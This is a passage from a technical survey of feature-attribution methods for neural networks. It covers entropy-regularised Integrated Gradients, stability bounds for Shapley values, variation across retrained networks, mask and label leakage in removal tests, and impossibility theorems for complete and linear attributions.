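(The word "stability" has another use in this literature. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if revealing a few more features to the model does not change the prediction.)

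### Entropy of the output, of the weights and of the map

Several methods for stabilising or checking explanations use entropy, but not all of them compute it from the same quantity. Output entropy is the entropy of the class probabilities. If a method divides credit among the features using weights that sum to 1, those weights also have an entropy, which is internal to the method. One can also rescale the absolute values of the finished scores to sum to 1 and compute the entropy of the result.

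For the spam filter at (1, 2), the output entropy is 0.275 bits. The two gradients are always equal, so a method that weights features by their gradients gives each a weight of ½, with an entropy of 1 bit. The IG scores of 0.151 and 0.302 become shares of one third and two thirds, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. Multiplying the filter's log-odds by 10 reduces the output entropy almost to zero but doesn't change the other two entropies, so of the three, only output entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

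*TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) uses the entropy of the finished IG map as one of three safety checks for image classifiers, hypothesising that low entropy means a focused and more interpretable explanation. It reports higher entropy for CIFAR-10 photographs than for images of digits or clothing, and suggests this is because the photographs are more complex. Map size also matters, because a map with more values has a higher maximum entropy. For the simplest network, the average was 7.40 nats out of a possible 8.03 on CIFAR-10 (92 per cent) and 6.06 out of 6.66 on clothing (91 per cent).

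Their "drift" score measures how far the IG map moves when the baseline changes from black to a blurred copy of the image, so it tests sensitivity to the baseline, not the input. Map entropy and drift had a correlation of −0.22 across models. Mahato and colleagues take this as a sign that focused maps are slightly more stable, but a negative correlation means that more diffuse maps tended to drift less. Training with their penalty on the entropy of the input gradients, which should make maps sparser, showed the same pattern. On digits, it lowered the simplest network's drift from 16.64 to 1.73 but raised its map entropy from 4.47 to 5.29.

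### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

The most direct attempt to stabilise IG with entropy comes from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows the usual straight path but divides up the output differently. At each step k, it takes the change in output since the previous step and shares it out using weights that sum to 1:

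ERIGᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ(xₖ) [ F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁) ]

The scores therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′) for any number of steps, whereas IG's total is only approximate when the steps are few.

To choose the weights, Myana and colleagues look for the most even distribution that still favours sensitive features. With gᵢ for the gradient of feature i, they maximise

−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ wᵢ gᵢ² ≥ γ

They use squared gradients because small random changes to feature i give the output a variance proportional to gᵢ². If γ is low enough for equal weights to satisfy the second constraint, the solution is equal weights. Otherwise, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives ln wᵢ = constant + λgᵢ², where λ is the multiplier for the second constraint. With τ = 1/λ, the solution is

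wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

This is the softmax function applied to the squared gradients, with temperature τ. A fixed γ would require a different τ at every point of the path. Myana and colleagues instead fix τ, usually at 3, so the effective threshold varies along the path. The maximum-entropy argument therefore explains the weights' exponential form, but experiments determine how strongly the weights favour sensitive features.

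The maximum-entropy principle normally selects probabilities for an unknown quantity. ERIG's weights are shares of a change in output that the method has already computed, so their entropy does not measure uncertainty about the label or the input.

A linear model illustrates the effect of τ. Let F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + x₂, so the third feature has no effect on the output. Moving from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to the input (1, 1, 1) raises the output by 3.

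| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (ignored) | Entropy of weights (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| ERIG, τ = 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ERIG, τ = 1 | 2.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| ERIG, τ = 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.58 |

At τ = 3, the ignored feature receives 16 per cent of the credit. An exponential is never zero, so ERIG gives every feature some credit unless the output changes cancel along the path. ERIG also lacks IG's factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so even a feature that equals its baseline value receives a share. In the spam filter, the word and the links each score 0.226, although the message contains twice as many links.

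As τ increases, the weights of N features approach

wᵢ ≈ (1/N) [ 1 + (gᵢ² − average of all gⱼ²)/τ ]

An attribution method that gave every feature the same share of the output would be very stable but useless. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and a model. A stability test, however, compares explanations only with each other.

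The weights also depend on the units of the inputs and output. If an analyst divides x₂ by 10 and adjusts the model to compensate, the gradient for x₂ rises from 1 to 10 and its square from 1 to 100. At τ = 3, ERIG then assigns almost all the credit to x₂, while the IG scores stay at (2, 1, 0). Rescaling every pixel from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies all squared gradients by 65,025, which affects the weights in the same way as dividing τ by 65,025. Measuring a log-probability in bits instead of nats multiplies the squared gradients by 2.08, so the features' percentage shares of the same information would change with the unit.

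### Two sources of change in ERIG

Myana and colleagues analyse what happens to ERIG when the input moves by η. Let F′(α) be the rate at which the output changes along the path, and let Δ stand for the change that η causes. To a first approximation,

ΔERIGᵢ ≈ ∫₀¹ [ wᵢ ΔF′(α) + Δwᵢ F′(α) ] dα

In the first part, the model response, the output changes at a different rate while the weights stay fixed. In the second, the weight variation, the weights change and redistribute the original output. Three constants bound the two parts: L₁ is the most the output can change per unit of distance, L₂ is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance, and D is the distance from baseline to input.

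size of model response ≤ (L₁ + ½L₂D) ‖η‖

size of weight variation ≤ L₁²L₂D ‖η‖ / (2τ)

For the second bound, moving the end of the path by η moves the point at α by αη, so the gradient there changes by at most L₂α‖η‖. Each gradient has norm at most L₁, so the list of squared gradients changes by at most 2L₁L₂α‖η‖, apart from terms in ‖η‖². The softmax multiplies a change by at most 1/(2τ), which gives L₁L₂α‖η‖/τ. The output changes along the path at a rate of at most L₁D, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½. Multiplying these together gives the bound.

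Doubling τ therefore halves the bound on the weight variation and leaves the bound on the model response unchanged. Myana and colleagues regard the model response as the change that a faithful method should show. However, the response itself still depends on τ. It also shrinks as the weights even out, because the same change in output is spread over more features. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, equal weights make the model response 388 times smaller than it would be if one value received all the credit.

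The analysis requires L₂ to exist, but it does not exist for ReLU networks because their gradients jump at kinks. The function max(x₁, x₂) is a small example, since it equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With τ = 3, ERIG gives (0.583, 0.417) at (1, 0.99) and (0.417, 0.583) at (0.99, 1). This change is much smaller than IG's, but it stays the same size however close the two inputs are, so no constant multiple of ‖η‖ can bound it.

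Myana and colleagues respond by replacing the network with its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, which is smooth. The smoothed network's L₂ is of order L₁/σ, so the bound on the total change grows without limit as σ shrinks and the smoothed network approaches the original. For a ReLU network, the theorem therefore gives a usable guarantee only for the smoothed version. Four of the six networks in the main experiment have smooth activation functions and avoid this problem, but even for those, L₁ and L₂ are too hard to compute to use the theorem to choose τ.

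### ERIG on eleven networks

Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with SmoothGrad and four path methods: IG, two variants that use different paths (Blur IG and Guided IG), and IDGI, which weights each step by squared gradients without a softmax. They used six networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, which has 37 breeds of cats and dogs. To measure stability, they changed every pixel value at random by up to 0.1, 50 times per image, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. For a 224 × 224 image, such a perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 22, far larger than the small ‖η‖ that the theorem assumes. The results therefore do not test the theorem, though they are still evidence about the method.

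On average, ERIG was about 55 times as stable as the next-best method on ImageNet and 38 times on the pets, or 47 times over all eleven networks. These averages combine three measures. Maximum sensitivity is the largest distance between the old and new scores, and the local Lipschitz constant divides this distance by the size of the perturbation. Relative input stability uses proportional changes in both scores and input, so it is the only one of the three unaffected by the overall size of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would improve the other two measures a hundredfold without meaningfully changing the explanation.

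The table shows how many times lower ERIG's figure was than the next-best method's on ImageNet, calculated from the published results.

| Network | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 116 | 11.7 |
| EfficientNet | 60 | 5.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 51 | 4.5 |
| ViT-Base | 31 | 1.4 |
| EVA-02 | 79 | 7.3 |
| DeiT3 | 200 | 12.7 |

ERIG was still the most stable method on the scale-free measure, but by a factor of about 7 on average. On one of the pet networks, ViT-B, it was the least stable of the six methods, with a relative score of 26.0 compared with 9.9 for the best. In a harder test, Myana and colleagues searched for the perturbations that changed the explanation most without changing the prediction. On every ImageNet network, ERIG did better than IG and IDGI, the only other methods included.

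The gain in stability did not bring a comparable gain in fidelity, measured by adding or removing pixels in order of their scores. ERIG's average lead over the strongest competitor was 0.44 per cent on ImageNet, and on the pets it trailed by 0.40 per cent. It came first in 9 of the 18 ImageNet comparisons. Its average lead there depends on one comparison, on MobileNetV4, where it was 16 per cent ahead. Without that result, the average would be slightly negative.

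These tests use only the pixels' ranking, which helps explain how ERIG can keep its fidelity while its weights are nearly equal. By the approximation above, tiny differences between the weights still rank pixels by their squared gradients, much as IDGI does. Myana and colleagues found that fidelity and overlap with the photographed object were highest near τ = 3, where most of the gain in stability had already appeared. At higher temperatures, the maps no longer separated informative pixels from the rest. The researchers warn that stability and low noise alone do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

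### Bounds for methods that remove features

Shapley values are much more stable than path methods near the kink in max(x₁, x₂). With a zero baseline, they are (0.505, 0.495) at (1, 0.99) and (0.495, 0.505) at (0.99, 1). They change little because they depend on the model's outputs, which hardly change, and not on its gradients.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general version of this. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance and missing features take baseline values or random values from the population, the Shapley values φ of d features satisfy

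‖φ(x + η) − φ(x)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖η‖

The bound holds because the worth of any set of features changes by at most L‖η‖. A feature's contribution is the difference between two worths, so it changes by at most 2L‖η‖. The same limit applies to an average of contributions. Combining d such changes into one distance gives the factor √d. In the example, L is 1 and the bound is 0.040, while the actual change is 0.014. The proof needs no limit on how fast gradients change, so it covers ReLU networks.

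The same argument applies to scores measured as information. Suppose the log-odds of a two-class model change by at most L per unit of distance. Entropy changes by at most 0.224 nats per unit of log-odds. With the same kinds of removal, the information-gain scores from the previous section therefore change by at most 2√d × 0.224L‖η‖ nats. As with ordinary Shapley values, these scores are stable because the model is smooth, and using entropy changes only the constant.

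Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee, with L replaced by L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the unknown features changes with the known ones. M is 0 when the features are independent, but it can be very large when they are strongly correlated, because a small change in one feature then implies a different range of values for the others.

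The order reverses when the model changes and the input stays the same. The Shapley values of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between their outputs. For conditional removal, that maximum is taken over only realistic inputs, whereas for the other kinds it is taken over all inputs. Lin and colleagues tested this with two logistic models that relied on different copies of the same feature. The explanations were almost identical with conditional removal and often very different with the other two. Conditional removal's advantage shrank as they made the copies less alike.

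Lin and colleagues also trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce L. The Shapley values for wine data, digits and photographs then changed less under noise, although strong weight decay made one photograph classifier less accurate. They call their bounds conservative. For perfectly correlated features, their estimate of M is infinite, but the changes they observed were modest.

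### Random seeds and settings

Many explanation methods have settings of their own. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied these settings for several of the seven methods they studied. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, two of which were ordinary networks and two of which were versions trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input. LIME, one of the seven methods, hides random groups of neighbouring pixels to estimate how much each group matters. Its maps sometimes changed visibly when only the random seed changed.

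Other settings affected the average quality of the explanations more than the seed did. In a test that adds pixels in order of their scores, changing the number of pixel groups in LIME moved the average result 130 times as much as changing the seed. For a method that searches for a small region to blur, the number of search steps mattered 74 times as much as the seed, and the blur radius 17 times as much. These figures compare averages over all the photographs, in which the random errors of individual maps largely cancel, so they do not show that a single map is stable when the seed changes.

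Drawing more samples reduces the effect of the random seed but cannot determine the right setting. Bansal and colleagues tested a method that slides a grey or black patch across an image and records how the prediction changes. When the image showed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map, because covering a small part of the ball did not affect the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. Each map correctly shows the effect of hiding a patch of one size, so estimation error does not explain the differences. Information-theoretic attribution has the same problem, since hiding a different region removes different information.

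The adversarially trained classifiers had steadier explanations. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to the images, the rank correlation between the gradients before and after was about 36 times as high for these classifiers as for the ordinary ones. They were also less accurate, at 51 and 56 per cent on ImageNet compared with 69 and 76 per cent for the ordinary ones.

Smoothing the explanation instead of the model can hide real differences between models. Bansal and colleagues compared the attribution maps of an ordinary ResNet with the plain gradients of its adversarially trained version. On a scale where identical images score 1, the similarity was 0.239 when they used plain gradients for both networks. It rose to 0.377 when they used Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals, for the ordinary network, even though neither network had changed.

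### Retrained networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much explanations vary when training starts from different random weights. They trained 30 networks of each type and computed, for each image, the average map μ and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score across networks. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, so a value below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than what they have in common.

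The table gives their results for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last column is an estimate of the cosine similarity between the maps of two separately trained ResNet18 networks, calculated from the ratio r as r²/(1 + r²). It would be 1 for identical maps and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Estimated similarity, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
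| IG | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of one layer into a coarse map, was the only method with ratios clearly above 1. Shapley values had the lowest ratios, despite their guarantee of stability under small changes to the input. Woerl and colleagues point out that a low ratio does not make a method bad, because a method that closely tracks what each network relies on should also show how the networks differ.

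Starting every network from the same weights raised the ratio for gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also contributes to the variation between networks. Averaging the maps of 30 networks increases the ratio about 5.5 times, which brings it above 1 for every method. The average is useful to a scientist who wants to know which parts of a tissue sample predict a disease, but not to an auditor of one deployed network, because it may not describe any of the 30 networks well.

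Comparing the networks' predictions might not reveal this variation. If all the networks give the same probabilities for an image, the mutual information between the label and the choice of network is zero, but their gradients at that image can still differ.

### Redundant features

Information theory predicts some of the variation between retrained networks. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, each has zero mutual information with the label once the other is known. A network can predict equally well from either, and the random seed may determine which one it uses. If both outcomes are equally likely, a fixed ranking of the two features can match at most half of the networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends this result to correlated features in general, for which no ranking that orders every pair can be both faithful and stable.

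In one experiment, 50 models were trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order of the two Shapley scores was unstable for 23 per cent of feature pairs. This rose to 37 per cent when the split between training and test data also varied.

If redundancy causes the disagreement, explanations should agree more often on groups of related features than on single features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports this pattern for networks that plan delivery routes. Across four training seeds, gradient explanations agreed on the most important stop about half the time and on the most important family of features 63 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network.

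The amount of variation can differ between networks even when redundancy is the same. Woerl and colleagues trained small networks of many designs on the same pictures of clothing, so the mutual information between pixels and labels was the same for all of them. Explanations varied least in the simplest linear networks, more in deeper networks, and much more in networks with ReLU units or another nonlinear step. Wider layers reduced the variation.

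## Testing whether the scores reflect information the model uses

An explanation can be stable and still highlight features that the model does not use, so a test of faithfulness has to involve the model. The usual choice is a removal test, such as Tan's ablation test. If deleting the highest-scored features greatly reduces accuracy, testers infer that those features carried information the model needed. Testers can also delete the lowest-scored features first, which should leave accuracy almost unchanged if the scores are good.

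Deleting a pixel means putting another value in its place, and a network may misclassify the result simply because it has never seen such images. Testers can avoid this by training a new network on the altered images. But Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the test then no longer examines the model the scores were meant to explain.

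The two versions can give very different results. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs that was about 85 per cent accurate. They took the 10 per cent of pixels that a smoothed version of IG scored highest and replaced them with the average pixel value. Accuracy fell to 44 per cent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 75 per cent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore did not come from missing class information.

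Retraining also hides which of several redundant features a model uses. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model relies on x₁ alone, deleting x₁ ruins its predictions. But a network retrained without x₁ can use x₂ instead and predict just as well, so an explanation that correctly identifies x₁ fails the test.

### Class information in the mask

The accuracy of a retrained network is a rough measure of mutual information. With two equally common classes and I bits of mutual information between the altered image and the class, the best possible accuracy is between (1 + I)/2 and the value above one half whose binary entropy is 1 − I. For I = 0.5, these limits are 0.75 and 0.89.

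Let C be the class, A the altered image and M the mask, which records the positions of the removed pixels. The chain rule for mutual information splits what A and M jointly reveal about C in two ways:

I(C; A, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; A|M) = I(C; A) + I(C; M|A)

Rearranging gives the decomposition that Rong and colleagues use:

I(C; A) = I(C; A|M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M|A)

A test with retraining measures the left side. On the right, I(C; A|M) is the feature information, which the remaining pixel values add for an observer who already knows the mask. I(C; M) is the mask information. I(C; M|A), which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information the mask would still add for an observer who has seen the altered image.

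Suppose each image shows an object on a plain background, and the class is the side on which the object lies. A good explanation gives the object's pixels the highest scores. Removing them leaves no evidence of the class in the remaining values, so the feature information is 0. But the hole is on the left for one class and on the right for the other, so the mask information is 1 bit. If the tester fills the hole with a colour that occurs nowhere else, the mask can be identified from the altered image, so the mitigator is 0 and the total is 1 bit. A retrained network can then classify every image correctly, and the test wrongly suggests that the removed pixels were unimportant. If the fill matches the background, all altered images look alike, so the mitigator is 1 bit and the total is correctly 0.

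When the test removes the lowest-scored pixels first, mask leakage raises an explanation's score instead. If an explanation's scores make the test remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, the explanation gets a perfect result without identifying any relevant pixels.

To measure mask leakage on real photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from smoothed IG, it classified almost 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Another small network could identify nearly every pixel that had been filled with the constant value, so the mitigator was close to 0. This helps to explain why networks retrained on such images were as accurate with half the pixels removed as with a tenth removed, and still reached 65 per cent accuracy with nine tenths removed.

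### Less visible replacements

Ideally, the altered image would be almost independent of the mask, and fully independent of it within each class. The mask information and the mitigator would then nearly cancel, because

I(C; M) − I(C; M|A) = I(A; M) − I(A; M|C)

Rong and colleagues try to approach this ideal by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect exact averages.

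They used each version of the removal test to rank eight attribution methods, all variants of IG or Guided Backprop. The table gives the rank correlations between these rankings for CIFAR-10 and Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, neighbours | Food-101, constant | Food-101, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
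| Highest first and lowest first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and not retrained, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not retrained, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With constant filling and retraining on CIFAR-10, smoothed IG ranked worst of four IG variants when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and best when the lowest-scored were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings on either dataset, and skipping it reduced the time needed to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

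The evidence that mask leakage caused the disagreement between the two removal orders is weaker. On Food-101, the two orders agreed less without retraining when the filling improved. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' results on this dataset were often very close, so small differences could change the ranking. They also tried filling with a generative network, whose replacements were the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10. If mask leakage were the main cause, this filling should have produced the most agreement, but the correlation between the two orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generator sometimes invented details, such as new markings on a dog, which may have distorted the test in a different way.

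Yang and colleagues propose testing attribution methods on a network with a known weakness. They train the network to change its prediction whenever a trigger pattern is present, so they know which pixels caused the change. They then replace the highest-scoring pixels with those from a clean copy of the image and check whether the normal prediction returns. This avoids unnatural replacement values and retraining after the explanation. However, a method that finds a planted trigger may do badly when the evidence is spread across an image.

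### Explanations that depend on the label

Most attribution methods explain one class at a time. If the user asks for an explanation of the true label, the choice of class can add information to the scores that the input lacks. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls this label leakage.

In their example, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. The explanation shows only x₁ if x₁ supports the true label, and only x₂ otherwise. Suppose x₁ is 0.9, so label 1 has a probability of 0.7. If the label is 1, the reader sees x₁ and gives the label a probability of 0.7. If the label is 0, the reader sees the uninformative x₂ and gives the label a probability of 0.5, although its probability given both features is 0.3. Averaged over all inputs, the surprise at the true label is 0.79 bits with the selected feature and 0.94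 bits with both features.

Ranking features by pointwise mutual information with the true label produces this explanation. The value is always 0 for x₂, while for x₁ it is positive if x₁ supports the label and negative if it does not. Scores can therefore measure information correctly, in bits, and still leak the label.

An explanation that depends only on the input cannot do this on average. Such an explanation E is a processed version of the input X, and the data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information about the label Y:

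I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; X), and therefore H(Y|E) ≥ H(Y|X)

If a reader derives the wrong probabilities from E, the average surprise only increases. The inequality applies to the values and positions of the selected features together, so it rules out label leakage but not mask leakage, which moves information already in the input from the values to the positions.

Explaining the predicted class also satisfies the inequality, because the prediction is a function of the input, but individual explanations can still mislead. Jethani and colleagues describe a patient whose predicted risk of death is 52 per cent. A doctor who reads only the passages that support this prediction misses those that count against it.

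They compared ten methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. Seven methods explained a chosen class, and three compared the whole distribution of class probabilities. They scored all the explanations with a network trained on randomly masked inputs, so it could not adapt to the masks of any one method. When the seven methods were used to explain the true label, the features selected by many of them predicted that label better than the full input did. The per-sample version of IBA, which uses the correct label too, had also been more accurate than the network it explained.

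SHAP-KL, one of the other three methods, computes Shapley values for the divergence game that Watson and colleagues also describe. SHAP-KL and a faster version of it each exceeded the full input in only one dataset, and only slightly. Theory rules out any true excess for these methods, so this small excess must come from estimation error. The larger excess of the class-based methods therefore probably comes from label leakage.

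The practical advantage of the distribution-based methods was small once the class-based methods explained the predicted class instead. On heart recordings, the best average log-likelihood was −0.068 for the distribution-based methods and −0.069 for the class-based methods. On retinas, the values were −1.400 and −1.443. The class-based methods did better on discharge notes, with −0.614 against −0.618.

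### Masks as codes for the class

Mask leakage can also arise when a network learns to produce explanations. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, train one network to mask an image and another to classify what remains. The masking network minimises

β I(masked image; image) − I(masked image; class)

The formula rewards masks that reveal little about the image and much about the class. With two classes, an easy way to do this is to hide every pixel for one class and show a few arbitrary pixels for the other.

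Zhmoginov and colleagues produced a similar failure by adding four solid rectangles to images of the digits 0 to 4. The masks often revealed rectangles and avoided the digit, yet accuracy was about 99 per cent. Revealing an extra random patch lowered accuracy to about 33 per cent for some digits, although it should never reduce the available information. When they added such patches during training, the masks concentrated on the digits and accuracy stayed above 93 per cent.

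Ordinary attribution methods can encode the class too. Let f = x₁x₂, where each feature is 1 or −1, and add a feature x₃ that the model ignores. From a baseline of zeros, IG gives (½, ½, 0) if x₁ and x₂ match and (−½, −½, 0) if they differ. Suppose a tester deletes every feature that scores below the average. This deletes only x₃ if x₁ and x₂ match, but both x₁ and x₂ if they differ. A retrained network can then identify the class just from which features are missing.

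In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) looked for this effect in nine artificial datasets built from AND, OR and XOR gates. Some inputs were irrelevant by design, and the gates determined which of the others were needed for each answer. They tested 12 methods, deleted low-scored inputs and retrained, for a total of 33,600 trained networks. Even where the original network had perfect test accuracy, every method sometimes scored a necessary input below an irrelevant one.

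The retrained networks often did better than the remaining inputs logically allowed. In some cases, two examples from different classes kept the same relevant inputs, but the retrained network still classified both correctly. The information separating them must have come from the irrelevant inputs or the gaps left by removing them. This rarely happened with IG, DeepLIFT and a sampling version of Shapley values on the simpler datasets. It happened consistently with all the methods on the most complex dataset, which combined its gates by XOR and used inputs with four possible values. Schwenke and Atzmueller could not determine the cause.

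### Drawing replacements from the data

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies "switch features", which affect the outcome only through the range in which they fall. For example, a café's profit might depend on hot chocolate sales below 20 °C and on iced coffee sales above it. If one network selects features and another learns to predict from them, the first can delete the temperature on every warm day, and the second can learn that a missing temperature means "warm". Temperature then looks unimportant on those days.

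Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a pair can omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range. In their experiments, the switch was positive half the time, so a pair could omit it in 50 per cent of cases. INVASE and L2X, two earlier methods that train both networks together, marked the switch as important in about 51 and 58 per cent of cases, respectively.

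The proposed remedy draws the missing features from their conditional distribution given the remaining features. If the set of features is chosen in advance, the altered input has the same distribution as a real one, so it doesn't show which features were replaced. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that leakage is impossible if the method either keeps each feature whole or replaces it entirely.

But an explanation method selects features based on the input, which can bring the leak back. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coins and let the label equal x₁. Suppose a selector never keeps x₁, and keeps x₂ only when it matches x₁. Fresh coin tosses replace the missing features, which here is exact conditional sampling. The altered inputs have the same distribution as real ones, yet the altered x₂ matches the label three-quarters of the time. It carries 0.19 bits about the label, although the real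 x₂ is independent of the label. Training would not favour this selector, because keeping x₁ whenever it is heads gives 0.31 bits for the same average number of features. Still, realistic replacements alone do not rule out leakage. The condition in Rong and colleagues excludes this case, because it also requires the mask and the altered input to be independent within each class.

Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so Hide&Seek draws each replacement from the feature's overall distribution. It also blends the actual and replacement values instead of choosing between them. Averaging two independent draws from the same normal distribution halves the variance, which a network could in principle detect.

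This did not seem to matter in the experiments. Hide&Seek recognised the switch in a median of 100 per cent of cases, and in more than 99.4 per cent on average even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. A closer approximation to conditional sampling did no better, and on one dataset it reduced the share of relevant features found from 98 to 89 per cent.

A method that prevents leakage can still select the wrong features. Ellinson and colleagues also used highly correlated customer records from a credit-card company and generated the labels themselves. On the three tasks with a switch, 28 to 39 per cent of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

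### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what a user can infer from attribution scores about the model's behaviour near an input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk of default, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

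Their theorems cover methods with two properties. One is completeness, which uses the average output over the baseline if the baseline is a distribution of inputs. The other is linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the score it would receive if its function were the whole model. IG and Shapley values have both properties. (*The Attribution Impossibility* describes the result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect.)

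Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user must decide from the scores alone between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. With random guessing, the two add up to 1. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no decision rule based on scores from a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher sum.

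Three models with a single feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

f₁(x) = x, f₂(x) = min(3x, 2 − x), f₃(x) = min(2x, 1)

All three outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged.

The general argument is the same. For any behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input and any score, one can change the function outside that neighbourhood until the difference from the baseline equals that score. This requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood and the model class to contain enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of moderate size do.

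In addition to these worst-case results, Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average, both in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. These findings address the possible objection that worst-case results don't apply to trained networks because they are not built to deceive anyone. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also gives a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups.

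Attribution is still useful despite the theorems. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimally small change. For larger changes, the user can alter the feature, run the model many times and look at the outputs. Complete scores still validly divide up the difference in output between the input and the baseline, though this is a separate question from how the output responds when a feature changes.

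### Whether scores in bits avoid the problem

Calling the scores information does not change what a user can infer from them. If the three functions above are the log-odds of two-class models, each model's output entropy falls from 1 bit at the baseline to 0.84 bits at the input. IG applied to entropy therefore assigns the feature 0.16 bits in all three models. A user cannot tell from that score whether increasing the feature would make the model more confident, less confident or neither.

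The information-gain and divergence games are not complete in the sense of the theorems, because they start from the uncertainty of the average prediction rather than the average uncertainty, but the same construction still works. With one feature, both scores depend only on the prediction at the input and the average prediction over the population. The model's slope at the input can change from positive to negative while these two values, and therefore both scores, stay the same.

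The theorems do not apply to IBA because its scores are neither complete nor linear, but the scores also have no sign to show the direction of an effect. The functional Fisher information of Gat and colleagues comes closer to answering the user's question. With independent noise, a score of zero means that the output does not respond to the feature anywhere around the input. The hospital could learn from this that the model ignores the watermark, but the applicant could not learn which direction to change a feature, because squaring the gradient removes its sign. SmoothGradSQ also averages squared gradients near the input and has the same advantage, although it is not defined in terms of information.
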